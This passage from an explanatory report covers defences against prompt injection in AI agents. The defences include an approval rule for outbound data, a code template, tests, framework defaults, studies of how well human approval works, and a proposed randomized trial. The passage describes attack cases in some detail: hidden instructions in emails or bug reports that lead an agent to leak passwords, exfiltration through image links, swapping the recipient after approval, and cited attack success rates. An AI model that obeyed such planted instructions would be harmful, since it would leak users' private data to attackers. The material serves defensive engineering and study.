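Finally, the patterns are much newer. Programmers have known for decades how to check a password, whereas the published estimate of how many tasks an agent loses by using CaMeL went from 7 percentage points to all of them in about a year. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, doubt that more engineering will fully solve prompt injection. In their example, an email requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should act on the email if this is true, but it can't tell from the email whether it is. A fixed rule for such statements will therefore either block genuine refunds or allow fraudulent ones.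 In one of their experiments, an automated attacker that invented plausible circumstances succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, compared with under 1% for fixed attacks.

The argument is informal and applies mainly to agents that cannot verify a claim. Still, a developer who declines to use an agent safety pattern may have understood it well, so low uptake does not always indicate a flaw in the catalog.

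### One rule in five forms

Suppose a catalog recommends a rule forbidding an agent that has read untrusted text to send data out without a person's approval. The rule resembles Meta's Rule of Two but is stricter, because it applies even when the agent has no access to private data.

As a **catalog page**, the rule might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | An agent reads text from strangers, such as emails or web pages, and can send data to other people or systems |
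| Problem | Hidden instructions in that text can make the agent send private data to an attacker |
| Solution | The software records when untrusted text enters a session. From then on, it holds all outgoing data until a person approves the exact recipient and content |
| Routes to cover | Email, chat, web requests, uploads, shell commands, other agents, and links or images in the agent's replies |
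| Consequences | Users get more prompts, and an unattended agent may have to stop. The rule doesn't prevent misleading summaries, and it fails if people approve without reading |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an agent's output can leak data through links and images. If a reply includes an image whose web address points to an attacker's server and contains private text, the user's browser sends that text to the server when it loads the image.

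If the page fails, it will probably be because few people read it and those who do use it to protect only email. A coding agent might also apply the pattern too loosely. PRECEPT's results suggest adding versions of it for particular kinds of code, such as "every function that makes a web request must go through the approval check".

A **code template** reduces the amount of interpretation:

```python
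class Session:
    def __init__(self):
        self.read_untrusted = False

    def read(self, source):
        if not source.trusted:
            self.read_untrusted = True
        return source.fetch()

    def send(self, recipient, content):
        if self.read_untrusted and not ask_user(recipient, content):
            raise PermissionError("The user did not approve this.")
        deliver(recipient, content)
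```

The `read` function sets a flag before any untrusted text arrives, and nothing in the session clears it. Once the flag is set, `send` delivers nothing unless the user approves.

Developers could easily break this by creating a new `Session` for each step of a task. The flag would start again at `False` while the model still had the stranger's email in its context. The contest team made the same mistake with its counter, which restarted with every transaction. An agent with long-term memory has a similar problem if it saves a note from an email and later treats the note as trusted.

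The template shows the user the same recipient and content that it delivers. Larger systems often separate approval from sending, and an attacker may be able to change the recipient in between. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) prevents this by tying each approval to a code computed from the whole request. The component that sends the data recomputes the code and blocks the request if anything has changed or if the agent has already used the approval.

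The **test** uses a script in place of the model. The script always tries to send data, so the result doesn't depend on whether a particular model resists the attack. It needs at least four cases:

1. The agent reads a stranger's email and tries to send a message, and the test refuses approval. Nothing may leave.
2. The test approves the message. It must reach the approved recipient and nobody else.
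3. The recipient changes after approval. Nothing may leave.
4. The agent has read only trusted text. The message must leave without a prompt.

Without the second and fourth cases, a program that blocked everything would pass. Developers have to repeat the cases for every route on the catalog page. The likely failure is that someone adds a tool for posting to a website without a test, and the old tests still pass.

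Microsoft has already built something close to the **framework default**. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a feature of its Agent Framework that labels content as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private. In the main example, an attacker's bug report tells an agent to read a file of passwords and post it as a public comment. The framework lets the agent read the file but then treats the agent's context as private, so it blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

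However, the feature is experimental and off unless a developer turns it on. Any tool the developer forgets to label counts as trusted, which is probably how this version would fail most often. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer but would produce more prompts, and experience with Android suggests many developers override a default that gets in their way.

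Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental support in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, though the support doesn't yet cover every tool. To add an existing MCP server to Microsoft's labelling system, a developer has to do three things for each tool: describe its output, write a function that carries labels from its inputs to its results, and choose a policy. Few developers are likely to do this for a server with fifty tools, so the makers of popular servers would have to supply the labels.

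A **release check** runs before each new version goes to users. It lists every tool in the finished product, confirms that each one has the four tests, and runs those tests with the product's real settings. This would catch an approval check that somebody turned off for debugging. Teams are likely to make more exceptions as deadlines approach, though, and the check would miss tools from MCP servers that users connect after the release.

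### The person who approves

All five forms depend on someone reading the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous ones get through. In a test summarised by the software vendor Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89%. Anthropic has an interest in these results, since it was explaining why a model should do most of the reviewing.

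The content of the prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, such as one showing only the command `python3 setup.py` and not what the script does. A prompt for the worked example should therefore show the recipient, the data and the source of the untrusted text.

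Asking less often would also help. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counted the approvals that different designs needed on AgentDojo. With the o3-mini model, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average across the tasks it completed. An agent that tracked untrusted text and asked only when an action would break a rule needed 32.4 and completed just as many tasks. The paper's rule for sending data is slightly looser than the one in the worked example, since it requires no approval if every recipient already has permission to read the data.

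Adding the Dual LLM pattern reduced the number to 18.8, because the planning model could often finish a task without reading the untrusted text. Developers who reject Dual LLM as too restrictive might therefore accept it as a way to reduce prompts.

Kolluri and colleagues also let the user approve a piece of text instead of each action that follows from it. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can approve the email once, which saves nine prompts. But a user who overlooks a hidden instruction in the email also approves that instruction.

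### The uptake chain in numbers

The percentages in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 projects need the rule:

| Step | Share that continues | Projects left |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know the rule | 60% | 600 |
| They choose it | 40% | 240 |
| They implement it fully | 50% | 120 |
| They keep it as the code changes | 80% | 96 |

In this example, most developers have heard of the rule, but only 9.6% of projects end up with the protection. That share would rise to only 16% if every developer had heard of the rule, to 19.2% if everyone who chose it implemented it fully, and to 24% if every developer who knew it chose it. The rule's authors should therefore make it easier to use before they promote it.

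Now suppose that every project uses a framework with the rule built in correctly, and 15% of developers switch it off. Then 85% have the protection, nearly nine times as many as with the catalog. The 15% may be optimistic, but if 45% switched the rule off, roughly the share of Android apps that allowed some unencrypted connections, 55% would have the protection. If only half of the projects used the framework, the 85% and 55% would fall to 42.5% and 27.5%.

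Attacks can still succeed in projects that have the rule, because users may approve dangerous requests. If users refused only 13.6% of them, as in the test of permission prompts, then across all projects the default would stop about 12% of attempts to send data, and the catalog about 1.3%. A rule that rarely interrupts users should stop a larger share.

### A trial with random assignment

To find out whether a pattern package works, researchers could recruit projects whose agents read untrusted text and can send data. They would give the package (the catalog page, template and tests) to a randomly chosen half of the projects at the start and to the other half a year later. Projects that share code or maintainers should be in the same group, or the package will spread to projects that are still waiting for it.

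A framework's makers could instead use a staged release, turning the default on for a random half of new projects for a few months and then for everyone.

The main result should be the share of all assigned projects that pass an attack test after twelve months. This has to include projects that ignored the package, because the teams that use it are probably more careful to begin with. Researchers should also record each earlier step, so that they can see where projects dropped out:

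| Step | What to count |
|---|---|
| Know | Maintainers who can describe the rule in a survey at the end of the trial |
| Choose | Projects with any code for the rule |
| Implement fully | Projects that pass the attack test on every route after three months |
| Keep | Projects that pass again after twelve months |
| Fewer failures | Leaks in simulated attacks, along with any real incidents |

They should also count the downsides, including ordinary tasks the agent no longer completes, prompts per day, and projects that switch the rule off.

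For the attack test, the testers run a copy of each project in a sandbox with a fake mailbox and web server. They put a unique string in a private file and replace the model with a script that tries to send the string out by every available route. They deny every approval request, then search everything that left the sandbox for the string and encoded versions of it. The testers shouldn't know which group a project belongs to. If they find a serious hole, they should record the result and then tell the maintainers, even if the project's group hasn't received the package yet.

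A second round with the real model would show how the whole agent behaves. The attacks should arrive in different places. In *INFUSE*, for example, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in file names, file contents, settings, terminal output and archives. Each attack also needs many attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in which the success rate rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 63.0% after a hundred. The researchers have to decide beforehand what counts as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues found an average success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the results and 15.4% when fixed software checks did.

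The number of projects needed in each group depends on the two shares the trial has to tell apart, *p*₁ and *p*₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, it is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a rise from 10% to 25%, this gives 97, so about 100 projects per group. If a fifth of the projects disappear during the year, the trial has to start with 125 per group, or 250 in total. Dai and colleagues' survey had only 157 popular projects, so researchers would probably have to include smaller projects or company code. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would require about 680 projects per group. Ten per group would usually be enough to detect the effect of a default that raised the share from 10% to 85%.

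Real incidents are too rare to use as the main outcome. Suppose 2% of unprotected projects have a leak each year and the rule halves that risk. If the package raises the share of protected projects from 10% to 25%, the overall leak rate falls only from 1.9% to 1.75%. Detecting that drop would take about 125,000 projects per group.

### Misleading measures

Some measures are popular because they are cheap, but they say little about whether a pattern protects anyone.

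| Measure | Why it misleads |
|---|---|
| Page views and downloads | They include readers who never use the pattern, and automated visitors |
| Citations | They show that researchers are interested, not that developers are |
| Keyword matches in code | In the invented example, a search could find all 240 projects that chose the rule, but only 96 have the protection |
| Developers' ratings | The student teams in the banking experiment preferred having patterns, with no detectable gain in security |
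| Number of blocked actions | It rises with false alarms and doesn't include the attacks that got through |

An attack success rate of zero can also mislead. *The Same Zero* (2026) compares defences that have the same score but offer very different guarantees. One is an instruction in the prompt to ignore outside instructions, so its score depends on whether the model follows it. Another uses software to check each tool call, for instance against a list of permitted recipients. Testing both with a scripted model that always follows the attacker's instructions would show the difference, because the prompt would have no effect but the software would still block a recipient who isn't on the list.
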